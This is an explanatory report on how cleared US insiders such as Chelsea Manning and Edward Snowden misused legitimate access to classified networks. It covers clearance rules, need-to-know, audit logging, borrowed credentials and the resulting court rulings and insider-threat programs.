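# Cleared insiders who misuse legitimate access in US national security agencies, and what their cases imply for AI systems

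## Clearance, need-to-know and system access are separate permissions

The United States government restricts its military and intelligence secrets to people with a security clearance, an official judgment, made after an investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a stated level. Some of the largest known losses of those secrets came from people who held clearances. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave journalists many of its files in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared intelligence with online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. All three worked on systems where an agency had given them accounts.

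A cleared insider is an employee, service member or contractor with a valid clearance and authorized access to a system. Insiders misuse that access when they use it for something other than their assigned and lawful duties, even if they leak nothing. For example, an NSA or FBI employee who looks up an acquaintance in a surveillance database has misused it. The government grants permission in separate steps, which helps explain how misuse can happen on a guarded system. One office decides whether to grant the person a clearance. Someone is then supposed to judge whether that person needs a particular piece of information, and an administrator sets up an account that can open certain files.

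### Classification levels and compartments

President Barack Obama set the rules for classified information in December 2009, in the order that the Information Security Oversight Office publishes as *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It has three levels, which differ in the damage that officials expect from an unauthorized disclosure:

- Confidential: damage to the national security
- Secret: serious damage
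- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage

In each case the official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that requires approval for a specific compartment in addition to a clearance, not a fourth classification level. A compartment usually protects one kind of source or method, such as intercepted communications or satellite imagery. A person with a Top Secret clearance but no compartment approvals may not read SCI. Outside the SCI system, a few senior officials can create special access programs, which add restrictions for unusually vulnerable information. Executive Order 13526 allows these programs only where the normal rules for the information's classification level are insufficient or a statute requires the program, and the group with access must stay reasonably small.

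Compartments limit who can see a secret, but they are still broad. The compartment for intercepted communications covers many countries and subjects, and an analyst approved for it needs only a small part of its contents for their work.

### What a clearance investigation judges

The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, sets the standards for clearances. The Director's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) list thirteen areas for officials to weigh. Four concern loyalty and outside pressure: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. Six concern private life: finances, alcohol, drugs, sexual behavior, psychological conditions and criminal conduct. The other three are personal conduct, the handling of protected information and the use of information technology. Officials consider favorable and unfavorable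 evidence together, under the "whole-person concept", and resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

A clearance is a prediction about character. Officials decide from indirect evidence that someone is an "acceptable security risk". According to the guidelines, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." An applicant with no debts, foreign ties or criminal record may still decide years later to copy a database. The guidelines also acknowledge that no amount of oversight can replace the integrity of the person who holds the secrets.

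Officials are replacing periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which automated systems constantly check public and government records, and an alert, for instance about criminal activity, prompts further inquiry. In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which performs about 95 percent of federal background investigations, said AI was also cutting the initial investigation from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Under the agency's approach, the software makes many small decisions and passes the result to a human. These changes keep the judgment of a person more current, but they don't establish whether that person needs a particular file.

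In the newest official count, about 5.4 million people had passed this judgment as of October 1, 2022. The count comes from *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. About 5 million of these people were Defense Department personnel or worked for its contractors. The count includes people eligible only for a "sensitive position", a post whose occupant could harm national security even without seeing classified information.

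An older, narrower count is more informative. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives 4,243,937 people eligible for a clearance on October 1, 2019, including 1,384,060 eligible at Top Secret. Only 2,949,756 of the total were "in access", meaning that an agency had also briefed them into classified information. The other 1.3 million were eligible but had no current access, often because they supported the military and might need it at short notice. *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the recent peak at 5.1 million in 2013, before a fall to about 4.25 million in 2015. Because the definitions differ, the 2022 figure does not show that the number has passed that peak. All these figures deserve some caution, because GAO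 auditors found that 63 percent of the 305 clearance statistics they checked, from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024, were inaccurate or incomplete.

### Who decides that a person needs to know

A clearance makes a person eligible for access to classified information but does not by itself grant it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains. Executive Order 13526 sets three conditions for access: an agency head or delegate must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a need to know the information. The first two are usually settled before the person starts work, but need-to-know can change with every document.

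*Executive Order 12968* (1995), issued by President Bill Clinton and amended by later presidents, gives the fullest account of how to apply need-to-know. The 1995 text defines need-to-know as a determination "made by an authorized holder of classified ..." that the recipient requires specific information for a lawful and authorized government function. The person who already has the information therefore makes the decision, and must verify the recipient's eligibility, confirm the need-to-know before sharing anything, and challenge requests that do not appear well-founded. A holder who knowingly shares information in violation of the order can lose pay or their job.

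The 1995 order uses a separate term, "need for access", for an employee's need for a particular *level* of classified information. This is easily confused with need-to-know. An analyst who handles Secret reports every day has a need for access at the Secret level, but that does little to establish which Secret reports the analyst needs.

The design is workable for paper files in a safe. When a colleague asks for a file, the custodian can ask what it is for. The custodian may know what the colleague is working on, and can telephone a supervisor if the answer sounds odd. Custodians do hand files to friends and senior officers without questioning them, and they also withhold files that another office badly needs. But someone who knows something about the work has to make a decision before the file is handed over.

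### What changes when the document is on a network

Once an office posts the same file to a shared server, people in other buildings and agencies can read it later, and the office may never learn their names. For example, an analyst with a Secret clearance whose job is to follow shipping in the Persian Gulf might open a diplomatic report about an election in South America.

The analyst first presents a credential, such as a password, smart card or digital certificate, as proof of identity. Checking the credential is called *authentication*, and it ties the request to an account. The server then checks whether the file's permissions allow that account to open it, which is called *authorization*. The permissions might be a list of users or a rule that admits anyone with a Secret clearance. If both checks succeed, the report appears on the screen. Neither check considers the analyst's *purpose*,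 so the server would respond the same way whether the analyst was following a supervisor's request, idly curious or planning to send the text to a journalist.

The law still requires need-to-know at this point, but in practice an administrator has decided it in advance for a whole group of users and a whole folder of files. Executive Order 13526 allows this, because it defines need-to-know as a determination made "within the executive branch" and doesn't specify that the holder of the information must make it. But the order also defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", so a user whose account can open a folder already has access to every file in it, including those the user never reads. Read strictly, the order requires the user to have a need to know all of them, but no agency could make that determination file by file for millions of files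 and many thousands of users.

The order also gives agency heads two competing duties. They must ensure that their networks keep unauthorized people out, and they must make information as accessible as practicable to people who meet the three conditions. Software can check a database for an eligibility decision or a signed agreement, but rarely for what an analyst's task requires on a given day. A network built for people who meet all three conditions will therefore tend to admit anyone who meets the first two. Users may also assume that having access means they have a need to know. Air Force investigators later found that staff in Teixeira's unit had confused the two.

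### The networks and the push to share

Three classified networks recur in the cases. The Defense Department runs SIPRNet, which carries information up to Secret, and other departments connect to it. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs JWICS, which carries Top Secret and SCI material across the intelligence agencies and the military. NSANet, the NSA's internal network, also holds Top Secret and SCI material. All three are separate from the public internet, but people use them in much the same way, with web pages, search engines, email, chat and shared folders.

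Their contents became available to many more people after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because agencies had failed to share information about the hijackers. By March 2000 the CIA had information that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member, held a US visa and that an associate, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Officials did not put the two men on a watchlist until late August 2001, and both were aboard the plane that struck the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks, concluded in 2004 that agencies had strong incentives to withhold information and few to share it. It recommended replacing the "need to know" culture with a "need to share" culture.

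The argument behind this still has force. Need-to-know works when the holder of a document can tell who else needs it, and often the holder cannot. An analyst in another agency may have the fact that makes a seemingly unimportant report significant, but cannot request the report without knowing that it exists. Congress responded in 2004 with a law calling for an information-sharing environment across the government, and by 2009 intelligence officials were writing of a "responsibility to provide".

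Executive Order 13526 made the change part of the general rules. An agency that receives another agency's classified information may pass it to a third US agency without asking the originator, if the recipient meets the three conditions and the originator has not marked the document as requiring permission. Sharing documents older than the order still requires the originator's consent. In an emergency that puts lives in danger, an agency head may authorize disclosure to people who are not eligible for access, as long as officials limit the disclosure and report it promptly.

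The case for sharing gave agencies good reason to let analysts find and read what might bear on their work. It gave them much less reason to let any account copy whole collections, or to leave those collections open to people whose jobs involve no analysis. Agencies could have widened search and reading while keeping limits on bulk copying, a middle course between the sealed files of 2000 and an open network.

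### Least privilege and audit logs

Computer security's version of need-to-know is least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access the job requires. The 1995 text of Executive Order 12968 sets similar legal limits. Agencies must keep the number of eligible employees to the minimum, request no more eligibility than they actually require, and end access when the need for it ends. Most of these limits concern how many people have access and at which level. Least privilege on a network must also cover folders, search tools, printers and removable drives, and somebody has to revise the settings whenever a person changes jobs.

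Need-to-know is hard to enforce for systems administrators, the technicians who run the network. They move files, make backups and repair accounts, which gives them wide access to stored material they seldom need to read. Engineers can separate the power to manage files from the power to read them, for example by encrypting files so that an administrator can move them without opening them, or by requiring a second administrator to approve sensitive actions. Both measures cost money and slow down repairs.

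Agencies that cannot narrow access in advance can still keep an audit log, a record of who opened, searched, copied or printed what, and when. The log is of little use unless someone reads it, but it can deter people who know about it, help investigators trace a leak, and reveal a change of habit, such as when an account that usually opens twenty files a day suddenly copies twenty thousand. It is much less effective against someone who reads a few documents at a time, because an analyst who opens a report on a foreign missile to write an assessment leaves the same entry as one who opens it to retype it at home. Some systems require users to type a reason for a search, but this helps only if a reviewer knows enough about the user's assignment to doubt the reason.

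### Borrowed and stolen credentials

A log also records the account in use, which may not belong to the person at the keyboard. An insider can ask a colleague for a password or use a terminal the colleague has left unlocked. The log will then show the colleague's account, and the server will apply the colleague's permissions, which may be broader than the insider's own. This is still insider misuse, because the person has a clearance and a place in the organization and gains this access through coworkers' trust.

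Outsiders use valid credentials too. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, many of them clearance holders and applicants. The hackers had entered its network with a contractor's credentials. They had no clearance and no job there, so a stronger identity check, such as a smart card that the user must insert, could have kept them out, though it would still have admitted an analyst with their own card.

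## Chelsea Manning: a junior analyst with the whole of SIPRNet

Chelsea Manning, then known as Bradley, arrived at Forward Operating Base Hammer, on the eastern side of Baghdad, in October 2009. She was 21 and had been in the Army for two years. As an all-source analyst in the intelligence section of a combat brigade, she combined reports of attacks, tips from informants and other intelligence into maps and forecasts for the officers who planned operations. In *United States v. Manning* (2018, on FindLaw), the Army Court of Criminal Appeals described her as an excellent analyst for her rank and experience. She held a clearance that covered compartmented intelligence and had signed two nondisclosure agreements. In 2008 she had made a slide show warning against posting sensitive information on the internet.

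### An account approved on paper

To get a SIPRNet account, a soldier in the brigade needed a clearance, a supervisor's approval, a completed request form and a signed acceptable use policy, which limited the network to official business and banned unapproved software. Captain Thomas Cherepko, who managed the brigade's network, described these steps at a pretrial hearing in December 2011, in testimony that the journalist Alexa O'Brien published in *Witness*. The brigade had more than 2,000 users and kept the signed policies in paper folders. Cherepko could not find Manning's copy when asked, or his own.

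None of these steps concerned particular documents. In their *Joint Statement for the Record*, senior Pentagon officials Takai and Ferguson (2011) put the number of Defense Department users on SIPRNet at 400,000 to 500,000. Each office chose what to post, and some protected their sites with passwords, so Manning could not read everything. But the officials named the large amount of data with little or no access control as a major contributor to the leak.

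The unprotected files included State Department cables, the reports that pass between Washington and its embassies. Patrick Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, told a March 2011 hearing that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had asked for a database of cables on SIPRNet and paid for it (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, 2012). The State Department chose which cables to post but not who could read them. Kennedy thought it would be a grave mistake for his department to decide which private or lieutenant, in any of 65 agencies, should see each cable. He expected the receiving agency to control access by its own people. But the database had no password, so nobody at the State or Defense Department decided whether an individual analyst needed a given cable.

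Manning's superiors also directed her to the cable database. In late December 2009 Captain Steven Lim emailed the intelligence section a link to it and told analysts to use the cables in their work. In testimony that O'Brien also published in *Witness*, Captain Casey Fulton, an intelligence officer who often relied on Manning, said that Manning's assignment gave her no reason to search for material on Iceland or Guantanamo, or to pull all the data from the Afghanistan database. But when the judge asked at trial, Kyle Balonek, one of Manning's supervisors, said that no rule stopped analysts from browsing SIPRNet in idle hours, according to Frontline's *Witnesses Testify About WikiLeaks Suspect's Computer Skills* (2013). Fulton's testimony amounted to a need-to-know judgment, but she gave it nearly two years after Manning had opened the files.

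### From backup discs to WikiLeaks

Some of the copying began as ordinary work. Computers at Hammer often crashed in the heat and dust, so analysts kept backup files on a shared drive and on CDs. In a statement to the court on February 28, 2013, which O'Brien (2013) published in *Transcript*, Manning said that around the turn of the year she had downloaded the incident reports from both wars to a disc as a backup, labeled it and stored it in the open. On January 8, 2010, she put the disc in her pocket, copied it to a laptop in her quarters, and returned it at her next shift. While on leave in Maryland, she spoke to a reporter at *The Washington Post* and left a message at *The New York Times*, without result. On February 3, she uploaded the reports to WikiLeaks, a website that published leaked documents.

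Back in Iraq that month, she sent WikiLeaks a cable about a banking dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands, which the site published within hours. She followed it with a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. In March she took assessments of Guantanamo detainees. She then installed Wget, a free program that downloads long lists of files automatically, and used it to collect the cables. She carried the files out on rewritable CDs. She later wrote in an online chat that she would bring in a disc labeled "Lady Gaga", erase the music and write the data over it.

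The U.S. Army's *Charge Sheet* (2011) gives the approximate size of each classified database, and the appeals court gave the number of email addresses.

| Material | Number of records | Period in which she took it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the Iraq war database | More than 380,000 | December 2009 to January 2010 |
| Reports from the Afghanistan war database | More than 90,000 | December 2009 to January 2010 |
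| Assessments of Guantanamo detainees | More than 700 | March 2010 |
| State Department cables | More than 250,000 | March to May 2010 |
| Military email addresses in Iraq | About 74,000 | May 2010 |

The judge found that Manning had stolen only part of the two war databases but all of the detainee and cable databases. The email addresses came from an unclassified network, and prosecutors offered no evidence that she had passed them on. She also sent WikiLeaks an Army counterintelligence report that described the organization as a security threat, and records of an investigation into an airstrike in Afghanistan.

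### How the Army found out

On May 20, 2010, Manning began chatting online with Adrian Lamo, a hacker, and told him what she had done. Lamo reported her to law enforcement on May 25, and the Army detained her within days. At the Senate hearing, Susan Collins, the committee's senior Republican, said her credit card company could detect an unusual charge almost instantly, while the military had apparently missed more than a quarter of a million downloads in less than two months.

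Thomas Ferguson, one of the two Pentagon officials, replied that this had been a choice. Many agencies in the United States had closed off removable media a decade earlier, but commanders in Iraq wanted analysts to move information quickly between networks, including those of coalition partners, and so, he said, "we took a risk". About 40 percent of the department's systems in the continental United States had newer security software at the time. The systems in Iraq did not, because they were a mix of equipment that was hard to modify. Officials relied on background investigations and worried mostly about outside intruders.

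At Hammer, the brigade needed to burn CDs to share information with Iraqi forces. Cherepko testified that no technical restriction stopped a soldier from burning classified files to a disc, and that the "only prevention was trust". Better monitoring might not have exposed Manning's first large download, since she could have answered an alert by pointing to the backup disc her colleagues used. She would have found it much harder to explain why an analyst of threats in Iraq needed a quarter of a million cables from embassies around the world.

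Computer records became useful once Lamo had named her. The Associated Press (2011) reported that an Army investigator, Special Agent David Shaver, found more than 10,000 cables on her work computer, along with other material linked to the username bradley.manning. He also found more than 100 searches for WikiLeaks and its leader, Julian Assange. The appeals court found that in March 2010 Manning had asked Assange for help browsing SIPRNet anonymously, so she seems to have understood that her account identified her. Nobody was checking which files she requested, even though her credential correctly identified her as the person requesting them.

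### Why supervisors kept her at work

Soldiers in the intelligence section kept music, movies and games on the classified shared drive. Cherepko deleted the music when he saw it, but it kept reappearing, and nobody was punished. He had not done the paperwork to certify the security of the brigade's network and did not know how. Balonek was supposed to oversee security in the room where the analysts worked but did not, according to a defense summary of his expected testimony in O'Brien (2012), *Investigations*.

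Fulton told the pretrial hearing that there were few supervisors and "we can't supervise everyone every second of the day", as quoted in eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach*. She said officers had to trust analysts to protect the material as they had been trained to. Nobody could watch every search, but the brigade could have checked discs as people left the room or asked for a weekly count of downloads from each account.

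Her supervisors had also seen signs of serious distress, which The Washington Times (2013) listed from court records. They referred her to therapy in August 2009, before the deployment. That December, while a soldier was counseling her for lateness, she overturned a table and threw the computers on it to the floor. In April 2010 Master Sergeant Paul Adkins wrote a memo about her blank stares and unfinished sentences, but did not send it to a superior. In May a supervisor found her curled on the floor, and later that day she punched another soldier in the face. Adkins testified that he had kept her in the section because her work was important to the mission.

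Adkins also told no superior about an email in which Manning described her struggle with gender and included a photograph of herself as a woman. He said he had feared the photograph would circulate among the staff. Her gender had no bearing on whether she would protect secrets. The violence and the breakdowns were better reasons to suspend her access, although most soldiers who lose their temper never leak anything. If the Army had suspended her access after the December outburst, she could not have collected the cables in the spring. But by the time of the assault in May, she had already taken almost all of the classified material.

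The secretary of the Army assigned Lieutenant General Robert Caslen to investigate how the Army had selected, trained and supervised Manning. Much of what is known about his findings comes from anonymous officials, whose accounts O'Brien collected from press reports. They said Manning's direct supervisor and a mental health specialist had both advised against sending her to Iraq. Her commanders sent her anyway because the unit was short of analysts, and each assumed someone else was dealing with her problems. The investigators did not fault the Army for granting her a clearance, since they thought something had changed in her life after she enlisted. The Army disciplined fifteen people but would not say what each had done wrong. Cherepko and Lim received letters of admonishment, and Adkins lost a rank.

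### Motives, sentence and harm

Manning told the court that the leaks were "my own decisions, and I take full responsibility for my actions", as the Federation of American Scientists (2013) reported. She hoped the incident reports would start a public debate about the wars and American foreign policy. The helicopter video troubled her because the crew seemed to enjoy the killing, and because Reuters had asked the military for the footage without success. She had told Lamo that she could have sold the documents to Russia or China, but that they belonged in the public domain. She also had personal reasons, since she felt isolated in her unit and valued her nearly daily conversations with a contact at WikiLeaks. The dispute over whether motives like hers make a leaker a whistleblower grew after Snowden.

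Manning pleaded guilty to ten lesser offenses and stood trial on the remaining charges. In July 2013 the military judge, Colonel Denise Lind, acquitted her of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge. Lind convicted her of six violations of the Espionage Act, five counts of stealing government property, one computer crime and several breaches of military rules. Prosecutors asked for 60 years in prison, the defense asked for 25, and Lind imposed 35. On January 17, 2017, President Obama commuted the sentence to time served plus 120 days, so she was due for release that May.

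The harm is harder to establish. Officials predicted dire consequences when the first documents appeared in July 2010. A Pentagon review that August found that the leak had not compromised intelligence sources or practices but could still cause significant damage, according to the Associated Press. That review came before WikiLeaks released the Iraq reports in October and began its mass release of cables in November, so it could not establish what harm those releases did. In March 2011 Takai and Ferguson told senators that the disclosures had endangered the lives of people who cooperated with the United States, but their statement gave no examples. Kennedy made the narrower claim that some foreign governments had become less willing to share information with American diplomats. Lind allowed evidence about actual damage only at the sentencing phase of the trial.

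### Whether opening permitted files was a computer crime

Sending classified documents to WikiLeaks was a crime however Manning had obtained them. Prosecutors also charged her under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It applies to people who use a computer without authorization and to people who "exceed authorized access", which means using permitted access to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain".

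Her lawyers argued in the *Defense Reply to Government Response to Renewed Defense Motion to Dismiss* (2012) that she had been entitled to open the cables, since they had no password and a captain had told the analysts to read them. The prosecution first argued that her access covered only official purposes, so she exceeded it when she looked for material to leak. Lind rejected this, concluding that Congress had aimed the law at hackers, including insiders who get into files that are closed to them, and that a bad purpose was not enough to violate it.

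Prosecutors then argued that Manning had exceeded her access by using Wget to obtain the cables, because the acceptable use policy banned unapproved software. Lind accepted this argument and convicted her on a charge that covered more than seventy-five cables. A second computer-crime charge, over the Iceland cable she had taken before she installed Wget, did not lead to a conviction under the act.

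The appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2018. The judges reasoned that Wget had bypassed the State Department's web portal and contacted the server directly. They also held that a written rule could limit access without a technical barrier. If Manning had clicked through the portal and downloaded seventy-five cables by hand, they wrote, the case would "present a different issue". The decision therefore depended on her use of Wget, and would have been the same if she had wanted the cables for her official work and then kept them without permission.

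The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that Manning had violated a use policy without breaking into anything, and that commanders rarely enforced the ban on unapproved software. Cherepko's pretrial testimony supports the second point. He had told his supervisors about games and other programs on the shared drive and knew of no action they took. But unlike the games, Wget changed how Manning reached the data and made it practical to copy the whole collection.

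The Supreme Court took up the same definition in *Van Buren v. United States*, decided on June 3, 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The justices held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. As the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains, users violate this part of the law by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Opening a permitted folder for a forbidden reason does not violate it. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that permission depends on circumstances, as when someone who may enter land for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another.

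*Van Buren* confirmed Lind's view of purpose and weakened the argument about Wget. The Army judges had relied on the word "so" in the definition, which they took to cover information obtained in an unauthorized *manner*. The *Van Buren* majority rejected a similar reading from the government, holding that "so" refers only to obtaining information through a computer that one may use. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the majority cited, explained in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that a violator has to bypass a gate that is down. Manning did not have to bypass one to reach the cables, because she already had access to them.

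In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the justices declined to decide whether only technical barriers can put a file off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too. A written rule that barred access to a folder might therefore still support a prosecution. The rule Manning broke restricted her tools but not her access to the cables, so it would be a weak basis for one. After *Van Buren*, liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether the account was allowed to open the file, which is much the same check a server makes. The government has to use other laws, such as the Espionage Act, against people who misuse files they were allowed to open.

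### Limits on removable media and the first insider-threat programs

The Pentagon's quickest remedy was to stop people from carrying data away. It had already blocked thumb drives on SIPRNet, but not CDs. By March 2011 it had disabled writing to removable media on about 88 percent of SIPRNet machines. Most of the others were in deployed areas such as Iraq, where units still had to pass information to partners and the Pentagon required two people for each transfer. New software on the machines would also report every attempt to write to a disc. The State Department took its cable database off SIPRNet but kept sharing cables through JWICS and its older distribution system.

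President Obama extended the response to the whole government in *Executive Order 13587*, which he signed on October 7, 2011. The Markle Foundation, which had long promoted information sharing, called the order a direct response to the WikiLeaks breach. The order made each agency head responsible for protecting classified information on the agency's networks, and required each agency to set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created an interagency group, now called the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence. The task force drafted minimum standards, which Obama issued in November 2012. Agencies had to monitor what users did on classified networks, train employees to recognize warning signs, and bring security, personnel and computer records together for analysis. Combining records addressed a weakness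 in Manning's case, where her sergeants knew about her outbursts but not about her searches for WikiLeaks.

Progress was slow. In early 2012, officials said they were monitoring SIPRNet and could report certain kinds of unusual behavior, and that knowing this deterred users, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). When the verdict came in July 2013, the Pentagon was still working on its insider-threat program and on smart cards that would tie each request to a person and eventually to that person's role. Takai and Ferguson had warned in 2011 that defining those roles would be difficult. They wrote that the cards could help keep a financial analyst out of large intelligence collections, but that a general intelligence analyst, as Manning was, would still need access to enormous amounts of data.

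## Edward Snowden: an administrator who also used colleagues' credentials

Tying accounts to roles, as the Pentagon planned after Manning's arrest, does little to limit a systems administrator, whose role covers the whole network. From the spring of 2012, Edward Snowden worked for the NSA in Hawaii as an administrator employed by the contractor Dell, and he began copying files in bulk that July. In late March 2013 he became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. In May he told his supervisor he needed medical leave and flew to Hong Kong. On June 5 *The Guardian* published the first article based on his files, about the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records. Snowden flew to Moscow later that month, and Russia granted him asylum in August. American prosecutors charged him with espionage-related crimes, but he has not stood trial.

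The most detailed public account of how Snowden collected the files is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which is openly hostile to him. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden, his co-workers or his supervisors, because they did not want to disrupt a possible prosecution. Instead, they spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. Many passages are also redacted. The review is most reliable on his network activity, where it cites the NSA's own forensic work, but its statements about what he told colleagues are secondhand at best.

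### What his job allowed

Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers for other NSA staff in Hawaii to use, so he needed an account that could read and copy files in bulk. On July 12, 2012, he began downloading files with two automated programs. One was Wget, which Manning had installed in breach of her brigade's policy. The NSA already had both programs on its network for administrators to use, so Snowden broke no similar rule by running them.

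According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden did not try at this stage to pick out programs that affected privacy. He copied everything he could from the NSA's internal pages and from the classified pages of other agencies. The committee accepts that his job allowed him to transfer this much data within the network, but the job did not allow him to gather data in order to take it out and disclose it. The two kinds of transfer could look the same at the time, because they differed only in what he meant to do with the files afterward.

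When Snowden joined Booz Allen, he began studying foreign hackers to help the NSA defend military networks. The NSA gave him access to more documents for this work, so he needed no colleague's help to reach them, and he later removed many of them.

### What his privileges allowed beyond the job

NSA employees kept files on personal network drives. Administrators can usually open such drives, for instance to restore a lost file or move a user to a new server. The House committee found that Snowden used this access to search colleagues' drives and copy what interested him, though his duties did not require it.

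Some of the drives belonged to people who were deciding whether to hire him for another job, and he searched them for personnel files and records of the hiring decision. The committee also says that he found a hiring test and its answers among the files he had taken, and used them to win an offer from Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received Snowden's files, disputed this in an article for The Century Foundation, a research group, writing that the military gives the same test to new recruits and that an engineer with Snowden's experience would hardly have needed the answers. The committee's evidence is a magazine interview with a senior NSA official, so the claim remains unsettled. The searches of the hiring managers' drives matter more, because they had nothing to do with repairing a network or exposing surveillance.

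Snowden's privileges gave him access to the drives as a whole, whether or not anyone had asked for a repair. An agency can limit this access by opening a drive to an administrator only after its owner reports a problem, and closing it when the repair is done. Every repair then takes longer, and someone has to check that the requests are genuine.

### A borrowed certificate and a captured password

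Snowden's account could not open everything on NSANet. In *Congressional Notification*, a memo sent to House Judiciary Committee staff on February 10, 2014, the NSA's director of legislative affairs, Ethan Bauman, described how Snowden used a colleague's credentials. Bauman wrote that on June 18, 2013, the colleague, an NSA civilian, admitted to FBI agents that he had let Snowden use his Public Key Infrastructure certificate to reach classified information. Such a certificate is a password-protected digital file that identifies its owner to other computers. The civilian knew that the NSA had denied Snowden the access.

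The civilian also typed his password at Snowden's terminal, at Snowden's request. Snowden captured it without the civilian's knowledge, which gave him "even greater access". The refusal had blocked Snowden only while he used his own account.

Bauman wrote that the civilian did not know Snowden meant to disclose anything. The NSA suspended the civilian's access to compartmented intelligence, revoked his clearance in November 2013 and told him it proposed to dismiss him. He resigned on January 10, 2014. In August 2013 the agency had also barred a member of the military and a contractor from its information and buildings over the same affair, but the memo does not describe what either did.

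Accounts differ on how many colleagues gave Snowden their credentials. In a November 2013 Reuters report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, one anonymous source said that officials had identified and questioned "a handful" of employees who gave him their login details, and had removed them from their assignments. Another said that Snowden might have persuaded between 20 and 25 people by telling them he needed their passwords to do his job. The House committee wrote that he had asked "several" co-workers for credentials, citing a July 2013 briefing by the NSA to its staff.

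Snowden called the Reuters report "simply wrong" in an online question-and-answer session, according to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014). MPR News' *NSA* reported a fuller denial, made in January 2014 before Bauman's memo became public, that he had stolen passwords or tricked "an army of co-workers". If the memo is right, he did capture one colleague's password without consent, but the memo describes only one such case, which is compatible with his denial that he tricked an army of them. The figure of 20 to 25 comes from a single unnamed source, whereas the memo reports a confession to the FBI. At least one colleague lent him a credential, and probably a few more did.

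Also requiring a physical card for each login would have solved only part of this problem. The captured password would have been useless without the card, but the civilian could still have inserted his card for Snowden, just as he typed the password. In KIOS's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data* (2013), Steven Aftergood, a secrecy expert at the Federation of American Scientists, said that colleagues regard someone with a clearance, especially someone who has passed a polygraph, as an insider and presume they are trustworthy. The civilian seems to have let that presumption outweigh the NSA's specific decision to refuse Snowden access.

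### Why nobody stopped him

The NSA's monitoring software could flag abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's downloads set off no alert. The House Intelligence Committee explains that large transfers between servers were part of his job. An alarm based on volume compares a user's activity with what is normal for that user or role, and large transfers were normal for his. A government official told NPR, in remarks that KIOS repeated, that colleagues had seen Snowden moving documents, "but it was his job".

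At some point in 2012, another systems administrator did notice that Snowden's personal drive held far more than most employees' drives, and asked what he was doing. Snowden named a task that fitted his duties, which evidently satisfied the colleague. The censors removed the description of the task. This exchange was close to the ideal of need-to-know, in which someone who understands the work challenges a request that looks odd. The colleague could judge whether the answer was plausible, but would have had to ask a supervisor to learn whether anyone had assigned the task.

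A clearer sign came in the spring of 2013, when Snowden had changed jobs but returned after hours to his old desk, a twenty-minute drive away. The committee found that his new job gave him no reason to go there. He used the desk to transfer files to removable media and take them out of the building. Comparing building records with job assignments could have raised a question that the volume of data alone did not.

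Security at the NSA's Hawaii site also lagged behind the rest of the agency, although Executive Order 13587 had required agencies in 2011 to set up insider-threat programs. The Los Angeles Times' *Three former NSA workers accused of aiding Snowden* reported that the site had not yet installed improvements that other sites had been adding since 2010. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged the weaker security to senators in February 2014.

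Clapper called the breach a "perfect storm" and told the senators that Snowden was skilled at "staying below the radar", MPR News reported. But the House committee found that none of the methods he used to gather files required advanced computer knowledge. He did understand where the NSA's monitoring was weak, which helped him remove the files. During the months he spent collecting them, however, he had little need to hide because the activity looked like maintenance.

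### An incomplete vetting record

Snowden worked for the CIA before he worked for NSA contractors, and the CIA knew of problems with his conduct that the NSA did not. While he was posted abroad as a communications technician, his supervisor recorded six counseling sessions about his behavior between October 2007 and April 2008. He later traveled home against orders for medical appointments. His supervisors recommended that he not return to the post, but his clearance stayed in good standing. When a contractor sponsored him for NSA work in March 2009, the NSA checked the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, found nothing against him and approved his access on April 7.

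An entry about Snowden appeared in the database soon afterward, too late for the NSA's check, and the system did not alert the agency. The entry's contents are redacted, but they were serious enough that the CIA refused him access to its information in 2010, when Dell tried to move him to a CIA project. Dell put him on leave for three months and then gave him a job that required no clearance. In early 2012 it moved him to the NSA in Hawaii, where he had full access to networks that carried some of the same agencies' intelligence.

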